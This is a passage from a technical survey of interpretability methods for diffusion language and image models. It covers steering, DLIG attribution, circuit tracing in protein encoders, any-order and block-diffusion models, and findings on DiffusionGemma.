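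Mazur and colleagues tested whether timing matters by multiplying the activations of the prompt's "cat" features by −30, either at the first two steps or at the last two, for 12 prompts with three images each. People who didn't know which images had been altered judged the results. The early intervention removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the 36 images, and the late one removed it from none. This is a good test of timing because the strength was the same at both times. It is weaker evidence about what the features normally do, because a factor of −30 pushes them hard in the opposite direction rather than just switching them off.

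A similar result in LLaDA would mean less, because no later intervention can remove the word "cat" once plain masked diffusion has decoded it. Late steering would therefore fail even if the model still relied heavily on the prompt. Researchers would have to compare only steps where the word was still masked.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether they could find better features to steer with a graph than with simpler methods. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a red one. They suppressed an image feature for red, alone or with three features from the prompt's stream, on eight prompts, with 30 images per prompt. The table gives percentages of the 240 images.

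| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Red and three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Red and three that are often active with it | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph's features did better on colour than features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects. Of the roughly 33 objects they destroyed, 30 came from a single prompt for a blue strawberry. On the other seven prompts, they destroyed close to 1 percent of objects. This is encouraging for circuit tracing, although the result depends on one set of features and one person's labels.

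The graphs also leave a lot out. After pruning, identified features accounted for 46 percent of the input to an image feature, and errors for 30 percent. The graphs don't cover the 38 blocks of the network between the traced features and the finished picture. Each of the 80 graphs explains one feature at one step, with no edges between steps.

Connecting the steps should be easier for images than for text, because an image sampler of this kind changes the picture continuously, which lets gradients pass through. Computing time would be a further difficulty for text. Mazur and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on an H100 processor to produce one graph. At that rate, following a single feature through 64 denoising steps would take about 43 hours, though a text model might be faster or slower.

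### Attribution to the prompt, layer by layer and step by step

A less ambitious approach asks only how much each position in the prompt contributed. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, proposed Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG) in October 2026. At step $t$, it begins with a score for the answer,

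$$F_t = \sum_i m_i \log p_t(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the target token at position $i$ of the answer, $p_t$ is the probability the model gives it, and $m_i$ is 1 for positions that count and 0 for others. The method then runs the model with the prompt and again with the prompt masked, keeping the current answer the same. If $a$ and $a'$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ in these two runs and $\Delta = a - a'$, the attribution is

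$$\mathrm{DLIG} = \Delta\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F_t\big(a'+u\,\Delta\big)\,du$$

Here $\nabla F_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Like the edge scores of EAP-IG, the formula multiplies a difference between two runs by an average gradient along the path between them. A position's score is the sum of its entries, and the scores of all positions add up to the full effect of the prompt on $F_t$.

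This total includes positions in the answer, which complicates comparisons between layers. Suppose masking the prompt "The capital of France is" lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 5. At the first layer, "France" might receive 3.5 and "capital" 1.5. A few layers later, attention has moved much of this information to the predicting position, which might receive 4.3, leaving 0.5 for "France" and 0.2 for "capital". After the last layer, the predicting position receives the full 5. Scores for most prompt words therefore shrink with depth in any model, however it uses the prompt.

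Aswal and Hudelot applied DLIG on three tasks to DiffuGPT-M, a masked diffusion model with 355 million parameters that started from GPT-2. They used 64 denoising steps.

The first task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. After fine-tuning, the model was right 63.6 percent of the time, but it answered "yes" far too often. It got 90.8 percent of the "yes" cases right and only 36.4 percent of the "no" cases. Aswal and Hudelot tested whether "yes" and "no" answers draw on the prompt at different depths. The average layer, weighted by attribution, was 7.017 for "yes" and 7.014 for "no", out of 24. This is reasonable evidence against a difference in average depth, though the two answers could still use different layers with the same average. The model did reach high confidence much earlier in the run for "yes" answers than for "no" answers.

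In the second task, the model had to use made-up facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus" to work out which of two statements was true. Some facts formed the chain to the right answer and others were distractors. Aswal and Hudelot measured how much larger the right chain's share of supporting attribution was than chance would give. The excess was 0.150 when the model answered correctly and 0.138 when it chose the wrong option. They conclude that the model finds the relevant facts even when it fails, and that its errors come from how it uses them. This is better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because DLIG doesn't measure how the model combines facts. There were also only 69 wrong choices, and the analysis excluded another 145 of the 500 answers because they named the wrong subject or an option that wasn't offered.

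For the third task, the model wrote the missing middle sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. Average attribution was slightly higher for the sentences on the left (34.2) than for those on the right (32.5). Aswal and Hudelot report that the model relies more on the context late in the run, and that this reliance increasingly predicts the quality of the sentence. In their appendix, however, total attribution to the context started at 102, fell to 59 and rose only to 64 at the end, although the figure of 102 comes from just 124 stories. Attribution also did not differ significantly between better and worse stories at any step.

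The choice of target is a more basic problem. By default, DLIG scores tokens that the model has already decoded, but the model is not trained to predict tokens at those positions. In one of Aswal and Hudelot's checks, the model's top choice at such positions matched the token already there only 78.9 percent of the time. Scores for tokens that are still masked, such as the ones the sampler decodes next, would be easier to interpret.

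The accuracy of the integral also needs checking. The experiments approximate it with 12 points, while the published test of whether the scores add up correctly used 200 and 1,000 points on a single run. Nguyen found that a related method applied to Steerling-8B failed to account for 72 to 88 percent of the change in the score with 8 points, and 18 to 21 percent with 256. That method starts from the input embeddings and is not directly comparable, but its results suggest that 12 points could be too few.

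Aswal and Hudelot present DLIG as a low-compute first check before causal experiments, and say that it doesn't identify circuits. That description is fair. DLIG can help rule out a simple hypothesis, such as the one about depth, without training any transcoders.

### Three explanations of "Paris"

The scores from DLIG and attribution graphs are answers to different questions. In May 2026, Nguyen proposed that researchers state the question in an "attribution contract" with five parts: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the process that generated it, and the features that can receive credit. For a diffusion model, Nguyen's questions about an intermediate state, a denoising stage and the final output each need a different contract.

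Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" in three steps:

| Step | Answer after the step |
|---|---|
| 1 | □ city □ □ |
| 2 | the city of □ |
| 3 | the city of Paris |

The probabilities below are invented. The last column is the fall in log-probability, so a larger number means more credit.

| What is explained | Change | Probability before | Probability after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
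| State: "of" at step 2 | hide "city" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| State: "of" at step 2 | hide "France" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Stage: the whole answer | disturb step 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Stage: the whole answer | disturb step 3 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 2.08 |
| Final output: the whole answer | hide "France" | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3.18 |
| Final output: the whole answer | hide "capital" | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

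A researcher can attribute a state to the prompt and to text the model has already written. At step 2, "city" is the main reason for "of", and "France" has little effect. An attribution graph of that pass could also show the features that connect "city" to "of".

For a stage, attribution assigns credit to steps instead of words. Here the sampler chose "Paris" at step 3. If it had filled in "Paris" first, step 1 would probably have received most of the credit, so the result depends on the decoding order as well as the network.

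To explain the final output, the researcher changes the prompt, reruns the whole process and finds the new probability of the original answer. "France" scores 3.18 on this test, compared with 0.06 when explaining "of". Both figures are correct because they measure different things. Nguyen warns against replacing the original answer with the model's answer to the changed prompt, because that would measure something else again.

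DLIG explains a state, since it keeps the current text fixed and never continues the run. It can therefore miss indirect effects of the prompt. Suppose the answer is "Paris, in France" and the model has already decoded "in France". Masking "France" in the prompt might then barely affect "Paris", because the decoded words already name the country. DLIG would attribute little of "Paris" to the prompt, even though the prompt led the model to write "in France".

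Keeping discrete choices fixed helps attributions account for more of the change in the score. Nguyen tested this on OLMoE, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. When the model chose these MLPs anew at every point of the calculation, the attributions left a median of 47 percent of the change unexplained, even with 200 points. Keeping the original choices reduced this to 17 percent. In Steerling-8B, Nguyen replays the order in which the model originally decoded its tokens, and the unexplained part generally shrinks as the number of points grows. Fixing the order helps the attributions add up, but it also prevents them from showing how the prompt influenced that order.

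The methods could be combined on the example. Disturbing each step in turn would show that step 3 is decisive. A graph of that pass could then explain the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon". This difference is a better target than the logit of "Paris" alone because the sampler's choice depends on it. Suppressing the graph's main features at step 3 and letting the model finish would test the explanation. This approach requires only one graph, and it handles the discrete choice by rerunning the sampler instead of approximating it with an edge.

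## Masked encoders, any-order models and block-by-block generation

Unlike autoregressive models, LLaDA and Dream use bidirectional attention, process the same positions many times, and can fill them in any order. If a tool fails on LLaDA, any of these properties could be responsible. Other kinds of model have only some of these properties, which helps to separate their effects.

| Kind of model | Attention | Passes over a position | Order of writing |
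|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | causal | one | left to right |
| Masked encoder | bidirectional | one | none, it only fills gaps |
| Causal any-order | causal along a shuffled order | one | any |
| Block diffusion | causal between blocks, bidirectional within them | many, until the block is finished | left to right between blocks, free within them |
| LLaDA and Dream | bidirectional | many | any |

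### A circuit for repeats in proteins

A masked encoder uses context on both sides but fills its gaps in a single pass, so it best isolates the effect of bidirectional attention. The most detailed evidence comes from protein models. In February 2026, Pomerants and colleagues examined how ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million) fill in a missing amino acid when the same segment occurs twice in a protein.

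The task had three variants. The first used random sequences of 200 amino acids with two identical copies of a short segment, and the second used natural proteins with identical copies. In the third, mutations had made the copies differ at up to half their positions. Both models were right at least 99 percent of the time on identical copies and about 79 percent of the time on mutated ones.

To find the circuit, Pomerants and colleagues scored whole attention heads and MLPs with a method closely related to EAP-IG. The corrupted input kept the same single mask but replaced every amino acid in the unmasked copy with a similar one. The researchers then gave every component outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted input and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

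$$F = \frac{L_{\mathrm{circuit}} - L_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{L_{\mathrm{clean}} - L_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average log-probability of the correct amino acid, and a score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. In ESM-3, about 14 percent of the components were enough to score above 0.85 on identical repeats, and about 17 percent on approximate repeats. Kong, Lee and Jo did not run this check on the edges they found in Dream, so the evidence for the protein circuit is stronger.

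The circuit found on approximate repeats performed better on identical repeats than the circuits found on identical repeats did, perhaps partly because it is larger. The smaller circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats, which suggests that handling mutations requires extra components.

Repeated searches consistently selected 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads. Of these, 99 attend a fixed distance to the left or right, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads. As in the small diffusion models that Catruna and Radoi studied, the induction heads attend from the mask to the matching position, using information from other heads.

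Two other measurements support this division of labour. The input had an average direct effect of 24.7 on the fixed-distance heads but only 0.8 on the induction heads, so the induction heads seem to rely on information that other components compute. Pomerants and colleagues applied the logit lens to each group's output at the mask. The induction heads were the first group to favour the right amino acid, in the middle layers, and the MLPs added to its score later.

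Most MLPs belong to the circuit, but about 3 percent of the neurons in each were enough to recover most of the circuit's performance. Many of these neurons respond to one amino acid or to a group of similar ones, so the researchers could label them without training an SAE. Such labeling may be easier in proteins than in text because the protein vocabulary is so small. The researchers gave each neuron the best-fitting label from a list, which inflates the match scores, although almost all neurons scored far above chance.

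Bidirectional attention alone therefore doesn't prevent attribution patching, neuron analysis or the logit lens from giving a coherent account. The study provides less evidence about masks, because each protein had only one mask.

### Dictionaries for proteins and text classifiers

SAEs have also produced recognisable features in masked protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes the best-known example, InterPLM, which found thousands of features in ESM-2 that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. The paper itself uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for the 6-billion-parameter version of ESM-C, with 64 features active at each amino acid. The dictionary's activations on 6.8 billion proteins are public.

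Features are easier to label in protein models because biologists have annotated individual positions, for example as part of a binding site. These annotations still apply when the amino acid is masked, so they could be used to label features that are active at masks. For text, grammatical roles taken from the original sentence could serve the same purpose.

Annotations can also mislead, because a feature that seems to detect a structure may only detect an amino acid common in it. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which trains SAEs on the part of the model ESMFold that predicts a protein's folded shape, includes a control for this. Text features at visible positions need a similar control. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses the annotations during training as well as afterwards. This may give more useful features, but it makes their match with the annotations weaker evidence about what the protein model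 had learned by itself.

There is less evidence for text encoders. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that links SAE features to a classifier's predictions and errors. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, for instance, one feature was active on sports statistics. Because a classifier gives one answer per text, a researcher can plot the probability of each topic against the feature's activation. The paper doesn't test whether bidirectional attention makes an SAE's dictionary better or worse.

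No one appears to have traced circuits with transcoders in a masked encoder. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to trace circuits in a model that identifies cell types from lists of active genes, but that model has the autoregressive Pythia architecture, so the result is not evidence about bidirectional attention.

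### When the previous token is not on the left

An any-order model can use masks and recompute every vector each time it writes a token, as LLaDA does when it decodes one token at a time. Or it can keep causal attention but apply it along a shuffled order, so that each token can attend only to tokens written before it, wherever they are in the text. The second kind of model computes each vector once, as an ordinary autoregressive model does, but the positions of its tokens don't show the order in which it wrote them.

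Suppose such a model writes "Anna sold old books" in the order "old", "Anna", "books", "sold".

| Written | Token | Left neighbour in the text | Token written just before | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | old | sold | – | itself |
| 2nd | Anna | – | old | old |
| 3rd | books | old | Anna | old, Anna |
| 4th | sold | Anna | books | old, Anna, books |

"Previous token" now has two meanings. For "sold", it could mean "Anna", the word on the left, or "books", the word the model had just written. The vector for "old" can never include information from its left neighbour, "sold", because the model computed that vector before it wrote "sold".

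This should change how induction works. Suppose the text contains "X B" and the model must fill the gap in "X □". If the model wrote the first X before B, the vector at B can record that X is on its left, and the usual circuit works. If it wrote B first, B's vector was final before X existed, but the vector at X can record that B is on its right. A head could then attend to that X and copy B from its vector. In a random order, each case occurs half the time, so a good model would need both mechanisms. The standard test for induction heads measures attention to B and would miss the second mechanism.

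Attribution graphs and the logit lens would need similar changes. The arrows in an attribution graph would run from tokens written earlier to tokens written later, so they could point left or right in the text. A logit lens readout would make sense only if the researcher knew which position the model was about to fill.

These are predictions from the architecture. There is little evidence about the internals of causal any-order models, and none of the studies of LLaDA, Dream, MDLM or SEDD includes one. Such a model would be a valuable test because it can generate tokens in any order without repeated passes. If a tool worked on it but failed on LLaDA, generation order would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

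Diffusion models can also decode tokens in any order, but they still work largely from left to right. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model decodes the left token of a pair before the right one. A random order scores 0.5 and a strict left-to-right order scores 1. The order in the example scores 0.67 for neighbouring pairs and 0.5 for all pairs. The diffusion models tested, including LLaDA, scored about 0.58 to 0.66 for neighbouring pairs and 0.88 to 0.97 for all pairs.

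When two tokens are far apart, their positions are thus a fair guide to which one these models decode first. Xue and colleagues note that the overall left-to-right trend also occurs when the sampler can choose any position. This trend is convenient for researchers, but it makes LLaDA a poor test of whether a tool works when generation order is free, since the tool could work partly because the model writes mostly from left to right.

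### What blocks restore

Block-by-block generation imposes a left-to-right order between blocks, but this alone doesn't restore the assumptions behind the tools. LLaDA can fill a long answer block by block while its attention remains bidirectional, so the vectors in a finished block still change as later blocks fill in. They stay fixed only if earlier blocks can't attend to later ones.

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. It first processes the prompt once with causal attention and stores the results. It then denoises a block, whose tokens can attend to the stored results and to one another. When the block is finished, the model processes it again with causal attention, stores the new results and never changes them. It uses the same weights for denoising and for the causal passes.

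The technical report describes the design but doesn't test which interpretability tools work on it. The table lists the design's expected consequences for the six assumptions.

| Assumption | Prompt and finished blocks | Block in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector is computed once | holds | fails |
| Information flows left to right | holds | fails |
| Every input is a real token | holds | fails, as many tokens are random |
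| Activations have a stable distribution | should hold | fails, as the noise level changes |
| The output is the next token | holds when the model writes left to right | fails, as the output is for the same position |
| One pass contains the whole computation | holds for what later blocks can use | fails |

Random tokens may be worse than masks for feature analysis because they are harder to recognise. For example, a random "goalkeeper" in a text about tax law can activate a sports feature. The choice of output row matters for the logit lens because the same weights need a different alignment between rows and token positions depending on how the model is run.

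DiffusionGemma needs about 12 denoising steps per block on average, so a 1,024-token answer in four blocks produces about 12,288 vectors per layer, plus 1,024 from the causal passes. LLaDA would produce more than a million per layer for the same answer if it decoded one token per step.

A researcher who wants to know what a later block can use needs only the 1,024 causal vectors, because only the finished text carries over from the earlier denoising steps. But the researcher can't tell from those vectors how the model produced a block. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it, leaving no trace of the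 3 in the finished text.

Other designs keep part of the causal structure without using blocks. In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) convert GPT-2 into a masked diffusion model whose prompt keeps causal attention and can't attend to the answer. The answer uses bidirectional attention and can also attend to the whole prompt. With the same starting weights and training, this gave a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 34.1 when attention was bidirectional everywhere. (GPT-2 with ordinary further training reached 18.9.)

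In DiffusionGemma, the prompt's vectors stay the same at every denoising step. Yao and colleagues, however, add a vector for the current mask rate to "all token positions". If those include the prompt, its vectors change at every step even though its attention is causal. Causal attention keeps a position's vectors fixed only if the input at that position also stays the same.

Three quarters of the layers in the dQwen3.5 models are recurrent, which means they read the text from left to right and compress it into a state of fixed size. Xue and colleagues left these layers causal and made only the attention layers bidirectional. Each attention layer comes after three recurrent ones, so within a single denoising step, no information from later text can reach a position until the fourth layer. Researchers could use this as a control by checking whether a feature that supposedly depends on later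 text is absent from the first three layers. Circuit tracing would be harder, because the usual method freezes attention weights and would need an equivalent for the recurrent layers.

### Tools tried on DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of computation between two points that people can interpret in DiffusionGemma. This chain can be 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the autoregressive parent model, if people cannot read the vectors that pass between denoising steps, but it is only 1.1 times as long if they can.

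To find out, they used the logit lens to reduce each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3 percent, and performance did not suffer. Even at the first steps, at least 85 percent of those tokens matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the final text. This supports the view that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the text, though common tokens can match by chance, since almost any stretch of 21 tokens contains a comma or "the".

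The logit lens was less successful inside the network. Engels and colleagues report that they "struggled" to make it work on intermediate layers and suggest trying a tuned lens. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* tried another correction, the Jacobian lens:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Like a tuned lens, it translates an intermediate vector into the format of the last layer, but it is computed from derivatives instead of being trained to match the model's output. Lenses fitted on Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma. The plain logit lens may therefore have trouble because intermediate vectors are in a different format from the last layer's, although the two studies used different tests.

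In the same post, probes for 56 concepts trained on Gemma 4 largely kept their accuracy on DiffusionGemma, and steering directions for 11 concepts largely kept their effect when moved between the models, with either causal or bidirectional attention. Yet the vectors themselves had become much less similar, especially in deeper layers. Further training and bidirectional attention each reduced the similarity. The effect of training was measured by comparing Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma in causal mode, and the effect of attention by switching DiffusionGemma to bidirectional mode.

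These results are the best evidence so far that findings can carry over from an autoregressive model to its diffusion version, but they mostly concern the easier half of the problem. The probes read the last position of ordinary text, and the steering acted on positions in the prompt, so neither tested a block that was still full of random tokens. In some cases, the Jacobian lens also detected a word at an earlier position than the one where it appeared in the text, so a concept does not necessarily originate where it is readable.

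Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps as an open problem, but *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* includes a simple version. The model had to write a letter and then the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it chose G and J. Partway through denoising, the researchers raised the probability of H in the first position but kept G as the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K. The effect was specific to simple shifts, and a similar test with multiplication found no significant effect.

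Dictionaries and circuits are still missing, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* doesn't cover Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues leave circuit analysis to future work, including whether a simple circuit explains what they call token smearing. In token smearing, the model sometimes predicts a word such as "bracket" before it has determined the word's position, and spreads the word's probability over many neighbouring positions until one is selected.
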